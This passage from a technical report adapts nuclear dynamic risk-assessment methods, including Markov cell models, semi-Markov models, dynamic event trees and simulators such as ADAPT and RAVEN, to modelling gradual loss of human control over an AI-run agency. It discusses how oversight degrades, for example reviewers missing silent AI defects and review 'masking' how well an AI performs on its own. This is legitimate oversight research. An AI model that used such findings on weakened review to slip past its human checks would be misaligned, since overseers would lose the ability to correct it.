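Interest in the technique grew when nuclear plants replaced analogue controls with digital ones. Work sponsored by the NRC had concluded that event trees and fault trees may not give satisfactory results for digital systems, and had identified Markov methods as a leading alternative, using criteria it described as subjective. *Cell-to-Cell Mapping Technique Application for Dynamic Reliability Estimation* (Prasad, Garg and colleagues, 2020) applied the technique to the water level in a tank and noted that analysts and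 regulators still had little consensus on using dynamic models.

Pinto, Gomes and colleagues, in *Models for the Reliability Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, give a worked example for the water level in a steam generator. Two sensors measure the level, a main computer with a backup works out a correction, and a motorised valve lets water in. The analysts proceed as follows:

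1. They list how each part can fail and at what rate. The valve, for example, sticks shut 1.7 times in 100,000 hours and sticks open equally often.
2. They cut the water level into six cells, from "failed low" at 11.2 metres or less to "failed high" above 13.2 metres.
3. They divide each cell into four subcells and run the simulator for ten hours from the middle of each, with every part held in a given condition.
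4. They count the runs that arrive in each cell. If three of the four runs from one cell end in the cell below, the chance of that move is 0.75.
5. They combine these chances with the probability that the parts are in each condition, and step the whole system forward.

In symbols, step 5 is

$$p_j(k+1) = \sum_{j'} p_{j'}(k) \sum_{n} g(j \mid j', n)\, u_n(k)$$

where $p_j(k)$ is the probability that the level is in cell $j$ after $k$ steps, $g$ is the share of runs that move from cell $j'$ to cell $j$ with the parts in condition $n$, and $u_n(k)$ is the probability of that condition. After 40 hours, the calculation puts the probability of a level outside the safe range at 2.8 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from too little water, because several of the computer failures leave the valve closed.

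That figure is probably much too low. The valve alone sticks shut during the first ten hours with a probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly 60 times the published result, and the water level would then have 30 hours to fall. The gap arises because the formula applies the overall probability of a stuck valve at every step, whatever the water level, although a falling level is itself a sign that the valve has stuck. If a valve sticks once in 1,000 cases and the steam generator empties after two steps with the valve stuck, the true chance of failure is about one in 1,000, but a model that redraws the valve's condition at each step gives one in a million. The remedy is to define each state by both a cell and a condition of the parts. Averaging the broken tests into each review caused the same kind of error in the agency example.

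Pinto and colleagues mention that the method also requires much more technical knowledge than a conventional analysis, that no general-purpose software builds the models, and that the results need further processing before anyone can use them.

### Blurring the clock

The technique has a subtler problem when applied to the agency. Suppose nobody corrects the decline, so that $h$ falls from 0.80 to 0.20 in exactly six years. Three cells of width 0.20 cover this range. In each one-year step, $h$ falls by half a cell, so two of the four starting points in each cell leave it and two stay. The matrix therefore gives every agency in the cell an even chance of moving down each year.

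An agency that has just entered a cell now has the same chance of leaving it at the next step as one that has nearly crossed it. Some simulated agencies therefore cross three cells in three years, and others take ten. The chance of crossing all three within four years is 5 in 16, or 0.31, compared with zero under the original rule. With two-year steps, agencies at all four starting points leave the cell and the error disappears, which is why the agency's matrix reproduced the tree exactly. An analyst can choose a step length that removes the error only when the drift has one constant speed.

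The continuous-time version of the technique has no step length to choose. It gives each pair of neighbouring cells a rate, which for a steady drift is the speed divided by the width of the cell. For the agency this is $0.10/0.20 = 0.5$ a year, and the probability of cell $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = 0.5\,p_{i-1} - 0.5\,p_i$$

where cell $i-1$ is the one above. A constant rate means that the time spent in a cell follows an exponential distribution, the only continuous one with no memory. An agency that has already spent three years in a cell still has two more to go on average, as if it had arrived that morning. With three such cells, the chance of arriving at 0.20 by year 4 is 0.32.

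Finer cells reduce the error slowly. With $n$ cells, each stay has a mean of $6/n$ years and, because it is exponential, a standard deviation of $6/n$ years too. The stays are independent, so their variances add up to $n \times (6/n)^2 = 36/n$. The standard deviation of the whole journey is therefore

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ years}$$

The true spread is zero, but the calculated spread is 3.5 years with three cells and 1.7 years with twelve. With twelve cells, the calculated chance of arrival by year 4 is still 0.11. Reducing the spread to half a year takes 144 cells.

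A better numerical solver does not remove the spread, which is part of the cell equations. Tombuyses and Aldemir (1997) compared ways of computing the continuous-time version and found one scheme preferable for short simulations and another for long ones, but both schemes only solve the same equations more efficiently.

The table gives the results when the reviews are restored with their usual chances of success and the stays between them are changed to be exponentially distributed with a mean of two years.

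| Loss of control | Exact rule | Memoryless stays |
|---|---|---|
| by year 4 | 0 | 0.11 |
| by year 6 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| by year 10 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| by year 20 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| on average after | 13.7 years | 13.7 years |

The memoryless model gives the same average time to loss of control, because each stay still lasts two years on average. But it would mislead a manager deciding how soon to hold the first review, because it predicts that one agency in nine will lose control within four years, which the rules make impossible.

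Some spread is real because institutions decline at different rates. *Discretizing continuous-time continuous-state deterioration processes, with an application to condition-based maintenance optimization* (De Jonge, 2019) starts from a model in which a machine wears by random amounts and never recovers by itself, then converts the model into a Markov chain. The analyst can set the randomness of the wear in the continuous model before choosing any cells, whereas in a chain with memoryless stays, the number of cells fixes the spread regardless of the evidence.

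### Stays of any length

A semi-Markov model removes the restriction to exponential stays. It keeps the states and the chances of moving between them, but the time spent in a state may follow any distribution. Let $L_i(t)$ be the probability of loss within $t$ years of entering state $i$. Then

$$L_i(t) = \sum_j p_{ij} \int_0^t f_i(s)\, L_j(t-s)\, ds$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that the next state is $j$, $f_i(s)$ describes how likely a stay of length $s$ is, and $L_j$ equals 1 for the lost state. The formula covers every possible length of the first stay and then restarts the clock from the next state. If every stay lasts exactly two years, it reduces to the matrix calculation.

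If each stay is instead equally likely to last any length of time from one to three years, the chance of reaching 0.20 by year 4 without corrections is about 2 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for exponential stays with the same mean. Veeramany and Pandey, in *Reliability Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, made this kind of change to a Markov model of a nuclear feedwater controller, allowing the time until the controller's next output to follow distributions other than the exponential.

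Fitting a semi-Markov model requires more detailed data than fitting a Markov model. To estimate an exponential rate for a Markov model, the analyst divides the number of departures from a state by the total time agencies spent there. Twenty completed stays that add up to 40 years give a rate of 0.5 a year, whether every agency stayed for two years or half left after a month and the others stayed for nearly four years. For a semi-Markov model, the analyst needs the length of each stay, including the time so far in unfinished stays, because dropping agencies that are still in a state would bias the estimate towards short stays.

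Around 50 completed stays would be enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 10 per cent, if their lengths roughly follow a bell curve. Few kinds of institution could supply that many, and the dates may be imprecise. An agency that measures $h$ once a year knows only to within a year when $h$ crossed 0.60, and a year is half of a typical stay.

Semi-Markov models also treat the lengths of successive stays as independent. But an agency with strong unions might decline slowly at every stage. If stays vary between one and three years but each agency keeps its own pace throughout, the chance of reaching 0.20 by year 4 is 17 per cent, eight times the chance with independent stays. To model this, the analyst would have to add the agency's pace to the state.

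### An event tree that can branch at any moment

The blurring comes from the cells, so another remedy is to do without them. Devooght and Smidts (1996) review a theory that keeps the physical variables continuous and lets the condition of the system, including errors by its operators, change at random moments. The central equation follows the probability density $\pi_i(x,t)$ of finding the physical variable at $x$ while the system is in condition $i$:

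$$\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[f_i(x)\,\pi_i\big] - \pi_i \sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_{ij}(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_{ji}(x)\,\pi_j$$

The first term on the right moves probability along the drift $f_i$, which may differ between conditions. For example, a tank fills when the drain sticks shut and empties when it sticks open. The second term removes the probability that leaves condition $i$ when a part fails or an operator acts, and the last term adds the probability that arrives from other conditions. The rates $\lambda$ may depend on $x$. This equation governs the continuous event tree.

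Izquierdo, Melendez and Devooght (1996) used this theory to prove that an ordinary event tree is exact only if every transition depends on the current values of the physical variables, as when a pump starts at a certain pressure. They also give approximate formulas for cases in which the response comes at a random time after the setpoint is reached. The agency example satisfies the strict condition because its reviews happen exactly at 0.60 and 0.40. An agency whose managers take an unpredictable time to act on an alarm would need the approximations, and an ordinary event tree could not represent one whose corrections can come at any moment.

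The rate-based version of the agency, in which corrections arrive at $0.5h$ a year, has a short equation. The agency has only one condition, and a correction moves $h$ itself, so

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial t} = 0.10\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial h} - 0.5\,h\,\pi, \qquad 0.10\,\pi(0.80, t) = \int_{0.20}^{0.80} 0.5\,h\,\pi(h,t)\,dh$$

The left equation moves probability down at 0.10 a year and removes corrected agencies. The right equation returns those agencies to 0.80. Agencies lose control at the rate $0.10\,\pi(0.20, t)$ a year, the flow of probability past the lower end, 0.20.

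### Steady drift and random jumps

Equations of this kind soon become hard to solve directly, so analysts often simulate individual histories. One suitable class of models is the piecewise deterministic Markov processes, which Arismendi (2021), in *Piecewise Deterministic Markov Process (PDMP)*, traces to a 1984 paper by M.H.A. Davis. These models keep the drift and sudden jumps of the general law of motion given earlier but leave out its small random movements. The state follows a fixed curve until it jumps, either at a random moment or when it reaches a boundary, and then follows a new curve from where it landed.

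The agency fits this description. In the original rules, $h$ falls in a straight line and jumps can happen only at the boundaries 0.60 and 0.40. In the rate-based version a jump can happen at any time, and the chance that none has happened within $t$ years of leaving 0.80 is

$$S(t) = \exp\big(-(0.4\,t - 0.025\,t^2)\big) \quad \text{for } t < 6$$

A program simulates a history by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and finding the time at which $S(t)$ falls to that number. If the number is 0.50, the correction comes after 1.98 years, when $h$ is about 0.60. The program then resets $h$ to 0.80 and draws again. If the number is 0.20, no correction comes in time, because $S(t)$ is still 0.22 when $h$ reaches 0.20 in year 6.

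This method needs no cells or time steps. Ten thousand histories are enough to estimate the probability of loss by year 10 to within about one percentage point. The average time to loss is 12.1 years, compared with 13.7 when reviews happen only at the two setpoints, because an agency can now decline for longer than two years before anyone tries to correct it.

### The tank, with and without heat

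Reliability engineers have tested these methods for decades on a tank with two inlet pumps and an outlet valve, an example that dates back to a 1987 paper by the nuclear engineer Tunc Aldemir. In 2008, Zhang, Gonzalez and colleagues simulated the tank as a process with steady drift and random jumps in *Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Dynamic Reliability*. The water starts at 7 metres. A controller switches the pumps on and closes the valve when the level falls to 6 metres, and does the reverse at 8. Each part can stick on or off and is then never repaired. The tank runs dry at 4 metres and overflows at 10.

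| Hours | Overflow | Dry-out |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.213 | 0.026 |
| 400 | 0.368 | 0.068 |
| 600 | 0.439 | 0.097 |
| 800 | 0.472 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.486 | 0.118 |

A second model, a Petri net (a diagram in which tokens move between places as events occur), gave the same two results at 1,000 hours. Zhang and colleagues concluded from this agreement that both methods suit any system with one continuous variable.

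The test is weaker than it looks, because the answer hardly depends on the water level. The tank overflows if both pumps stick on, or if one pump sticks on and the valve sticks shut. It runs dry only if both pumps stick off and the valve sticks open. If each part's listed rate applies both to sticking on and to sticking off, multiplying the probabilities in these combinations gives 0.486 for overflow and 0.118 for running dry at 1,000 hours, without simulating the water. The level takes about 80 minutes to rise from 8 metres to 10, while the parts typically work for hundreds of hours, so the exact time of a failure makes almost no difference.

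The second version of the tank heats the water, and failure rates now rise with temperature, becoming about 80 times higher at 100°C than at 20°C. The temperature depends on the water level and the inflow of cold water, so an early failure can change how soon the next one comes, and counting combinations no longer works. Zhang and colleagues simulated a million histories of this version in under 17 minutes and estimated the relative error for one of the accident probabilities at 0.13 per cent. They plotted their results beside a published solution by continuous cell-to-cell mapping but gave no figure for the difference.

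An analyst can use the same comparison of speeds to decide whether an institution needs a dynamic model. If control could disappear within weeks and reviews came once a decade, a fixed tree would be enough. In the agency example, the decline takes six years and the reviews come two years apart, so the outcome depends on the order and timing of events.

### The cost of more detail

Each added variable multiplies the number of cells. If the agency model tracked $h$, staff skill, caseload, budget and the quality of the AI, each divided into ten intervals, it would have $10^5$, or 100,000, cells. A full transition matrix would have ten billion entries and take up about 80 gigabytes, though most entries would be zero and a program need not store those. Filling the matrix, with four starting points along each variable, would require $4^5 = 1{,}024$ short simulations per cell, or about 102 million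 in all. At one second each, they would take one processor more than three years.

Ten cells per variable are also too few to model timing accurately. For the agency's six-year decline, they would produce a false spread of 1.9 years. Reducing that spread to half a year takes 144 cells, and using 144 for each of the five variables would make 62 billion cells. Pinto and colleagues warn that even models with several thousand states may be beyond practical computation. Computers have improved since those warnings began, but the number of cells grows much faster than computing power.

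Simulating histories avoids the cells but can take a lot of computing time. *Dynamic Reliability by Using Simulink and Stateflow* (Zhang, de Saporta and colleagues, 2013) describes an industrial feedwater system with four continuous variables and seven components that can combine in about 900 billion ways. A matrix of that size is too large to write out, but simulating one 18-month history took only 10 to 20 seconds. Simulating 100,000 histories would therefore take one processor 12 to 23 days. Estimating the probability of a rare accident takes far more histories than estimating that of a common one, because most runs end without an accident.

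Coarse cells distort a model most near a point of no return. In Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and delegation, with the settings used earlier, people lose their skill roughly when delegation exceeds skill minus one sixth. That line crosses the cell covering skill from 0.4 to 0.5 and delegation from 0.2 to 0.3, with about a fifth of the cell's area on the losing side. Under the equations, each starting point in the cell has one certain outcome, but a model that records only the cell can at best give them all a one-in-five chance of loss. Uncertainty about the exact starting point then appears as randomness in the outcome. An analyst could use small cells along the line and large ones elsewhere, but only if the line's position is known beforehand.

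## Connecting the tree to a simulation

In the agency example, $h$ falls in a straight line, so a program can calculate its next value with one subtraction. A reactor's temperatures, pressures and water levels all affect one another, so engineers calculate them with large simulators. One of these, Sandia's severe-accident program MELCOR, has more than 600,000 lines of code, according to Jankovsky (2019). To build a dynamic event tree for a reactor, engineers pair the simulator, which contains the physics, with a second program called the driver, which contains the branching rules and the probabilities.

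### How a driver and a simulator take turns

Boniface (2021), in *Development and Benchmarking of RAVEN with TRACE*, connected RAVEN, a driver from Idaho National Laboratory, to TRACE, the NRC's simulator of water flow and heat in reactors. The two programs alternate:

1. The driver writes an input file for one branch and starts the simulator.
2. The simulator runs until it meets a "trip", a condition that the analyst has written into the input file, such as a time or a water level. It then saves the state of the plant and stops.
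3. The driver reads the output to find out why the run stopped. If the plant has failed or the simulated period is over, the branch ends there.
4. If a branching rule stopped the run, the driver creates a folder for each outcome, copies the saved state into it and changes the inputs that differ between outcomes.
5. The simulator restarts from the saved state in each folder.

Saving the state avoids repeated work. Suppose a 24-hour accident splits into two branches at hour 20. Simulating each branch from the start would cover 48 hours, while the tree requires simulating the first 20 hours once and the last four twice, or 28 in all.

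Boniface tested the connection on a pipe with three possible changes in flow, at 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The flow starts at 3 kilograms a second, and the system fails above 5.5. The first change adds 2, the second removes 1 and the third adds 0.55, so failure requires the first and third changes without the second. The probability of each change is the fraction of a 100-second period that has passed when it could occur, so the probability of failure is $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.042$. Boniface's tests of this kind gave the expected branch probabilities.

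Much of the remaining work was dealing with mundane problems. For example, TRACE cannot read an input number longer than 13 characters, and it occasionally writes the same time step twice, which makes RAVEN fail.

### Four programs

Sandia and Ohio State University developed ADAPT to work with almost any simulator. The simulator must read its inputs from text, save its state, stop on a condition set by the user and produce output from which the driver can determine why it stopped. Jankovsky says ADAPT has about 10,000 lines of code, of which a user has to write about 200 to connect a new simulator. ADAPT runs branches on many computers at once. The analyst supplies the branch probabilities.

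ADAPT can also combine simulators. In a study of a reactor leak, MELCOR calculated the release of radioactivity, and a second program calculated the dose to a worker sent to deal with the leak. The worker's task failed if the dose exceeded the maximum the worker would accept, which was drawn at random.

RAVEN can grow a dynamic event tree, draw random histories or combine the two. It can also build a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator fitted to earlier runs. A surrogate saves a great deal of time but is reliable only for conditions similar to those in the earlier runs.

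EMRALD, also from Idaho, simulates random histories instead of growing a tree. The analyst draws a diagram of each component's states, such as "pump running" and "pump failed", and specifies the events that move the component from one state to another. The program draws random times for the possible events, jumps to the earliest, updates the diagrams and continues. It can call a reactor simulator or use a surrogate model, which can cut the time per call from minutes to microseconds.

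ADS-IDAC differs most from the others because it simulates the people as well as the plant. The ADS part grows the tree. It originally followed one path to the end, went back to the previous branch point, reset everything to that moment and took the other path. Later versions divide the branches among several computers.

The crew model's name, IDAC, stands for information, decision and action in a crew context. Parhizkar describes three kinds of simulated operator: a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant. The plant model passes its state to a separate module for the control room's instruments, and the operators work from those readings. They take in information, decide what it means and what to do, and act on the plant, which changes the next readings. Factors such as stress affect each stage. A reasoning module added in 2019 gives the operators a memory and rules for diagnosing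 an accident from what they know.

In Acosta and Siu's earlier model, the analysts judged directly how likely a crew was to change its diagnosis. In ADS-IDAC, a wrong diagnosis can result from what the instruments showed and how the operator reasoned. This better explains why the crew went wrong, but it still depends on analysts' judgement, because they write the rules for how the operator reasons.

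| Program | How it produces histories | How it represents people |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Grows a tree and runs branches in parallel | Branches for whether and when someone acts |
| RAVEN | Tree, random sampling or both | Random times of action |
| EMRALD | Random histories, one event at a time | States and events, as for equipment |
| ADS-IDAC | Grows a tree | Simulated operators who read, decide and act |

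The separate instrument module may be the most useful idea in ADS-IDAC for an agency handing its decisions to AI, because it could represent the broken tests described earlier.

### A reactor blackout in 600 branches

In *Dynamic generation of accident progression event trees* (2008), Hakobyan, Aldemir and colleagues used ADAPT with MELCOR to study a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. They assumed that the backup water supply to the steam generators had also failed. The steam generators then boil dry, and hot gas from the reactor heats the surrounding metal until something bursts.

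The hot leg, the surge line or the thin tubes in the steam generators could fail first. The hot leg and surge line are large pipes, and if either bursts, it releases the pressure into the containment building and the tubes survive. If the tubes burst first, radioactivity can bypass that building. A single MELCOR run predicts that the surge line bursts first, so an analyst who relied on it alone would conclude that the tubes are safe.

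Real metal varies, so the team replaced the fixed bursting point with a probability. MELCOR tracks accumulated heat damage as a number $R$ and normally assumes a burst at $R = 1$. In the study, the probability that a part has burst by the time its damage reaches $R$ is

$$F(R) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln R}{0.4}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The team branched at the five values of $R$ where this probability reaches 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent, the lowest of which is 0.518. At the second branching, the chance of a burst is $(0.25-0.05)/(1-0.05) = 0.21$, because only parts that survived the first branching get that far.

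The tree had about 600 scenarios, each covering up to 33 hours of simulated time, and took about 15 days to run on 32 processors. In 80 per cent of blackouts, power came back before the fuel was damaged. In 0.3 per cent of cases, the tubes burst and radioactivity bypassed the containment building, an outcome the single run had ruled out. In another 2.8 per cent, the building failed later from rising pressure.

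Hakobyan and colleagues say the 0.3 per cent figure illustrates the method and does not describe a real plant. They think using only five branching points introduced a significant error, and the judgement behind the probability curve a larger one. Some MELCOR runs also crashed, and an analyst had to work out by hand how each crash might affect the result.

Running 310 branches in parallel on 32 processors took a week, compared with two and a half months on one processor, so 32 processors made the work only about ten times faster. Each branch has to wait for the branch it split from to finish, which leaves some processors idle.

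Because the branching points are values of $R$, an analyst can recalculate every probability in seconds, without running MELCOR again, if an expert proposes a different curve. Similarly, people who disagree about an institution could assign their own probabilities to one set of simulated histories, provided they agreed on the simulator.

### Where nuclear practice stands

In November 2023, the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, held a workshop on the role of dynamic probabilistic safety assessment (PSA, another name for PRA) in safety decisions. According to the NEA's *Discussing dynamic probabilistic safety assessment and its role in risk-informed decision making*, 70 experts attended and heard 24 presentations. The workshop was part of a task called "Dynamic PSA – Preparing for the Future", whose final report was ready in 2025.

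According to a summary by Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, at least eight dynamic PRA tools had published case studies. These covered both damage to the reactor core and what happens in the containment building afterwards. Some produced findings that a conventional PRA might not reveal as clearly, such as how much equipment is enough to prevent an accident and how much operators' actions matter.

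A 2016 study by the French utility EDF, which Boniface reviews, modelled a pool of used fuel with three cooling systems. In a 100-hour loss of the outside source of cooling, the chance of losing all three systems was 1.16 per cent, but the chance that the water fell far enough to expose the fuel was only 0.10 per cent. A large pool takes a long time to heat up and boil away, so crews have time for repairs. An analysis that treats the loss of all three systems as the accident would overstate the risk of exposing the fuel about elevenfold.

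Dang and colleagues list several obstacles. The tools produce so much data that analysts struggle to identify what matters. Dynamic PRA has no equivalent of conventional PRA's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause an accident. Neither the companies that might submit a dynamic analysis nor the reviewers know what criteria would apply, how long a review would take or what it would cost.

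The tools are also hard to compare because researchers test their methods on different problems, as O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues point out in *Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study*. They propose a shared blackout case, but it includes only late or forgotten operator actions, not wrong ones, so it would be a weak test of a crew model like IDAC.

Regulators have considered at least one dynamic analysis, which Oklo, an American reactor developer, ran with ADAPT in a pilot for the NRC. In 2019 the NRC asked, among other things, whether a dynamic PRA could meet the relevant industry standard, which was written for event trees and fault trees, and how Oklo would rank the importance of equipment without the usual measures. Jankovsky notes that the standard allowed other methods if their results were equivalent or better. But until someone wrote guidance, practitioners would have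 to convince reviewers on their own.

That gap in guidance remained in July 2026. The NEA group was planning a benchmark on how to process the results and a paper on the state of the field. The group recommended a pilot of the review process only as a longer-term step, which suggests that regulators still had no settled procedure for accepting a decision based on dynamic PRA. All 22 countries that answered its latest survey reported a growing role for PRA in general. At the same conference, *Simulation-Based Probabilistic Reliability Techniques for Complex Nuclear Safety Systems*, by Abdelnaeem of the reactor manufacturer Framatome, presented dynamic event trees as a complement to the conventional method, useful for digital controls and operators' actions.

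### What could replace the reactor simulator

To apply these tools to an institution, an analyst needs a program that calculates the institution's next state from its present one. The simplest kind solves equations for averages, such as those for the constant decline of $h$ or for skill and delegation. Such programs run almost instantly and need few inputs, but they can give misleading results when staff differ widely, as in the divided office described earlier.

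System dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s to study industrial firms, captures more of the institution's structure. It represents a system as stocks, such as the number of trained staff, and flows that raise or lower them, such as hiring and retirement. Feedback loops connect the two. It still uses totals and averages, but it handles delays well.

Suppose the agency has 40 experienced reviewers who can each judge 200 cases a year. They cover 8,000 of its 10,000 cases, so $h$ is 0.80. One in ten reviewers leaves each year and is replaced by a recruit who has finished two years of training. If managers stop hiring because the AI seems to work well, $h$ stays at 0.80 for two years while earlier recruits finish their training. Then the number of reviewers falls by a tenth a year, and $h$ reaches 0.60 about 4.7 years after the freeze.

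If the review at 0.60 succeeds and hiring resumes at once, no recruit is ready for two years. In that time the number of reviewers falls from 30 to about 24, and $h$ falls to 0.49. It then takes more than four more years for $h$ to return to 0.60. The original example, in which a successful review immediately restores $h$ to 0.80, looks far too optimistic.

A system dynamics model can also include the reasons for the freeze. In one loop, mentioned earlier, weaker checking makes the AI look safer, so managers see less need to hire. In another, public complaints increase the pressure to hire. The outcome depends on which loop is stronger, and the analyst has to quantify both.

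Agent-based simulation represents individual people, each with their own rules, and computes the result of their interactions. It can show effects that averages hide. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. The same reasoning applies to 40 reviewers who may start to skim their cases when colleagues do. If one reviewer skims regardless of the others, another after seeing one colleague do it, another after seeing two, and so on up to 39, all 40 end up skimming. If the reviewer who needed one example instead needs two, only the first reviewer skims, even though the average threshold has barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.525.

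An agent-based model is harder to connect to a driver. The saved state has to include every person's situation and memory, as well as the position of the random number generator. Otherwise two branches can differ because of luck as well as the event that separated them. Each branch may also need many repetitions. For example, 100 repetitions of each of the agency's 143 paths over 20 years would produce 14,300 histories. Computers can easily handle that many, but the behavioural rules are a greater problem because few agencies have records of how their staff influence one another.

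System dynamics seems the best starting point because the agency can count its staff, recruits and cases, and because training delays make a large difference to the result. Agent-based simulation is worth the extra effort if there is evidence that habits spread between colleagues.

### Joining an organisation to a conventional PRA

Risk analysts have already tried to connect a model of an organisation to a PRA. *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems* (Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh, 2009) presents a method for including the organisational causes of accidents, which lie behind the equipment failures and human errors that PRA normally counts, and demonstrates it on airline maintenance. Mosleh had also helped to develop ADS.

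The method combines several techniques because no single one suits both an organisation and a machine. System dynamics represents how the organisation changes over time. A Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each combination, represents uncertain influences. Fault trees and event sequence diagrams, which are similar to event trees, represent how errors and failures lead to an accident.

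The agency can illustrate the chain, with invented numbers. Suppose the system dynamics model gives a 30 per cent chance that a reviewer is under heavy time pressure this year and a 70 per cent chance in five years. The Bayesian network gives the chance of missing a wrong decision as 10 per cent without heavy pressure and 40 per cent with it. The overall chance of a miss is then

$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.19$$

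this year, and 0.31 in five years. In the fault tree, a wrong decision harms someone only if the AI makes an error, the reviewer misses it and the appeal fails. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of 10,000 cases and half of appeals fail, the number of people harmed rises from 19 to 31 a year.

This approach lets an analyst keep an existing PRA and update its inputs as the organisation changes. It suits a hospital or an airline that becomes more accident-prone as its staff lose control of an AI system. It suits gradual disempowerment less well, because the PRA at the end of the chain still requires a distinct accident. If the agency's loss of control is itself the outcome, the analysis could stop at the organisational model, and the fault tree would add little.

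The Bayesian network also needs a probability for each combination of causes. Five causes with two levels each produce 32 combinations, and an organisation is unlikely to have data on most of them.

### What the tools assume

Kunsman, Dunagan and colleagues (2008), in *Development and Application of the Dynamic System Doctor*, think that ADAPT could analyse any complex system if an event tree can represent it, a computer code can simulate how the events could unfold, and that code has switches to turn events on and off. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ADAPT*, the program can handle any physical system for which a suitable simulator is available.

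The agency example meets these conditions. An analyst could write its rules in an afternoon and connect them to ADAPT, which would return exact-looking probabilities. The software cannot check whether a simulator resembles the real system. ADAPT would work equally well with any of the three declines compared earlier, even though they lead to loss of control years apart.

Reactor engineers can rely on MELCOR because others have compared it with experiments and with data from real plants, but even a mature simulator leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Contribution Analysis of Uncertainty Parameters in MAAP5 Dynamic Event Tree Simulation* (Kinoshita, 2026) varied 31 uncertain physical quantities across 93 simulated runs of a blackout in MAAP5, another established simulator. Core damage began between 2.3 and 3.9 hours into the accident, and its estimated probability varied by a factor of five. No simulator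 of an institution has been tested in a comparable way, and there is no reason to expect its uncertainty to be smaller.

The tools also need a clear end state. Kinoshita counts the core as damaged when the fuel's metal cladding passes 1,473 kelvin. Engineers can justify that figure by how the metal behaves, but the agency's threshold of 0.20 has no such basis.

Finally, a simulator's equations stay the same throughout a run, but institutions can change their own rules. A parliament might create a review body that isn't in the tree, or abolish one that is. People also react to forecasts, as Jedlička argued. Managers who read that $h$ will reach 0.40 in year 4 may start hiring in year 3, and the model needs a rule for that too.

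## Estimating the inputs and testing the model

A model of the agency needs five inputs: the starting level of human control, the speed of its decline, how often someone tries to correct the decline, the chance that a correction works, and the point of no return. An analyst studying a real agency would have to estimate all five instead of inventing them, and would find reasonable evidence for the starting level of control but almost none for the point of no return.

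Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on how to model AI risk. They sort the possible evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and consider how best to combine them an open problem. The workshop focused on misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, so its lessons apply to a slow loss of control only by analogy.

### The starting level of control

An agency can measure its starting level with the planted errors described earlier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes such a test for staff who approve an AI agent's actions. The test blocks each planted action before it takes effect, so an error that staff miss does no harm. The paper also lists as evidence how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. These records are easier to collect, but a low rejection rate is as ambiguous here as in a benefits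 office.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing is not a substitute for measuring their performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes failed visibly. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

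If office work resembles these tasks, $h$ can fall even when reviewers lose no skill. Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of visible errors and 30 per cent of silent ones. When half of the AI's errors are visible, they catch 60 per cent overall. If a better AI makes fewer visible errors, so that only a tenth of its remaining errors are visible, the same reviewers catch 36 per cent.

Some public agencies already collect useful records. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) draws on audits of SNAP, the American food-aid programme. Each month, state auditors recheck the files of a random sample of households, re-interview the recipients and work out the correct payment. If such an agency handed its decisions to AI, the audits would provide correct answers for judging both the AI and its reviewers.

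However, the audits would have to record more than the final payment. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) uses the term "masking" for review that hides how well an AI performs alone. In its example, the AI is right in two thirds of cases and reviewers correct 70 per cent of its errors, so 90 per cent of final decisions are right. Final accuracy can also hide a decline in the reviewers' performance. If the AI improved to 85 per cent and the reviewers caught only a third of its errors, 90 per cent of final decisions would still be right. An agency can measure the AI's accuracy and the reviewers' performance separately only if it keeps the AI's draft alongside the final decision.

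### The speed of decline

To estimate drift, an analyst needs the same measurement at several dates, and usage logs are the most plentiful source. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

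Approvals alone would suggest to an analyst that control is falling, although interruptions alone would suggest the opposite. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking every step to watching for trouble. Selection may also explain part of the trend. The data cover people who signed up within the previous five months, so those who had reached 750 sessions were very heavy users and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

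Delegation can also increase suddenly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on several paid plans now start in a mode where an automated classifier screens the agent's actions. The company reports that this mode matched or outperformed human approval in its own safety tests. A single product decision changed the default for many users, and a gradual trend fitted to earlier logs would not have predicted it. A model of an agency that buys its AI from a supplier should therefore include sudden changes that the supplier makes.

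Evidence on the loss of skill is thinner, because the studies behind the skill-loss models each supply only a single figure for it.

### Corrections and whether they work

Administrative calendars and laws are the best evidence on how often corrections happen. SNAP has a real setpoint, a payment error rate of 6 per cent. From October 2027, a state at or above that rate must pay at least 5 per cent of its benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full. A state near the threshold has a strong reason to act, but it may do so without improving its reviews. Chohlas-Wood mentions that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme.

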